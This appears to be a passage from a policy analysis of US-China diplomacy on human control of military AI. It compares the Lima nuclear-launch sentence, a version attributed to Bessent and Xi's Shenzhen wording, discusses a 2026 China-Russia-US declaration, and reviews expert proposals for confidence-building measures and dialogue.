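| Case | Lima sentence | Bessent's version on launching operations | Xi's words in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fires a nuclear missile by itself | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
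| Software starts a conventional missile campaign | Not covered | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A drone selects a patrol boat and sinks it | Not covered | Probably permitted | Arguable |
| A ship's guns shoot down a missile automatically | Not covered | Permitted | Arguable |
| A swarm picks new targets after an officer launches it | Not covered | Permitted | Arguable |
| An officer has ten seconds to approve a large conventional attack | Not covered | Permitted | Arguable |

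Xi's formula is the broadest and least definite. It could forbid only the first two of these things or all six, depending on what counts as control, and China could use it for years without defining control.

Bessent's version extends Lima to conventional war but requires less of the person. It would also be easy for China to keep. The Communist Party has no intention of letting a machine start a war, for the same reasons that it would not let a general do so. In its 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, China went further in one respect, saying that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Under Bessent's version, the PLA could go ahead with nearly all the targeting software and uncrewed weapons it wants, provided an officer gave the first order.

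Confirmation from Beijing would show that China's consent is not limited to nuclear subjects, but not that China accepts demanding rules when only Washington asks for them, because this rule would require so little. Agreement to a bilateral text on testing, records or review by senior officials, like the measures in the Political Declaration, would be stronger evidence. The two governments announced nothing of that kind in September, and the Trump administration's dislike of international controls makes it doubtful that anyone proposed one.

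### Nothing on human control in the three-way declaration

After their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi joined Russian President Vladimir Putin in issuing a written statement. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. In the last, the three leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

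The declaration mentions neither AI nor human control, although the sentence from Lima would have fitted easily. Two of the three governments had already affirmed that sentence, and American officials had wanted Russia to do the same since 2024. China was the host and could have blocked any wording it disliked.

The omission is only weak evidence that China would refuse such a principle in a small group of leaders, because any of the three could have kept the sentence out. Russia had the most obvious reason to do so, given its reputation for nuclear systems that blur human control. It is also possible that nobody proposed the sentence. Reuters reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

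China did agree to a dialogue on nuclear risks, after suspending its arms control consultations with Washington in 2024. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention cutting arsenals. Trump has long wanted arms reduction talks among the United States, Russia and China, but China has consistently refused because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. A dialogue without a timetable falls short of such talks and is easier for Beijing to accept.

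### Making a pledge concrete

Perry World House called automated nuclear launch "relatively easy to disavow", and a war that no human starts is also relatively easy to disavow. A pledge against either helps officers only if they know what it requires of them. Chinese and American specialists have proposed several ways to make those requirements clear, but they disagree about how ambitious to be.

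MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than become an arms control-style negotiation. They would limit it to shared dangers such as cyber threats, "weapons-related misuse" and AI that fails unexpectedly, and would exclude export controls. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, citing the 2024 Geneva meeting, which stalled.

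Their plan has a good chance of surviving a quarrel, because neither side would have to concede anything and unreliable AI is a problem for every army. American and Chinese engineers could compare ways of testing whether image-recognition software fails in bad weather without revealing which missiles use it. But China complains most about export controls. If the Americans leave them out of the talks, Chinese officials may wonder what they gain by attending. Including them could lead to an exchange of grievances like the one in Geneva.

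Lonergan's case for confidence-building measures allows for a little more. Under the Shenzhen sentence, each government could start by voluntarily telling the other what it considers a "major" operation. The two sides could also give notice before exercises with large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, or agree on a standard message for a drone that is no longer under its operator's control. An admiral who received such a message would have a reason to wait before firing back, but would also have to consider that it might be a lie. The two sides would therefore need to set up the practice before a crisis and have it work a few times in minor cases.

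Some Chinese experts make similar arguments. One of them, Teng, told China Daily that cooperation "can be limited to areas of shared risks", including crisis communication, the safety testing of models, and attacks by non-state groups. He compared this with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely. China Daily, an official newspaper, printed the comparison even though Chinese officials have often been wary of Cold War models that treat China as the new Soviet Union.

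Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. It wants both sides to consider the possible benefits and identify red lines that each can accept. One such line might let software sort satellite data but forbid it to transmit a launch order that no person has just approved. That would rule out relying on a standing order given years in advance, which the Lima sentence leaves open. The centre recommends that scholars, think tanks and retired officers keep discussing these questions in unofficial talks, which can build agreement among experts before governments commit themselves.

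The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua have tried that method for seven years, leading a dialogue on AI in national security. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman describes it as taking place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The main obstacle he mentions is the political relationship, which continually affects the talks from outside. Experts can agree on a sensible red line and soon find that neither government wants to be seen accepting it.

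On 16 November, around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. In the same interview in which he announced the agreement on military AI, Bessent alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models had played a part in cyberattacks and called America's technological lead the best defence against them. He insisted that the competition would not affect the agreement. He may be right about a statement on who launches a war, but competition is more likely to affect a measure that requires engineers to show each other how their systems fail.

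American politics is another obstacle. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the summit with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment". An administration accused of bowing to rivals might find a general principle easier to defend than a detailed arrangement with the PLA.

Reuters expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their officials have to write an action plan for the relationship. If a joint document from the meeting or the planning contained Bessent's sentence, China would have accepted wider language on military AI from Washington alone.
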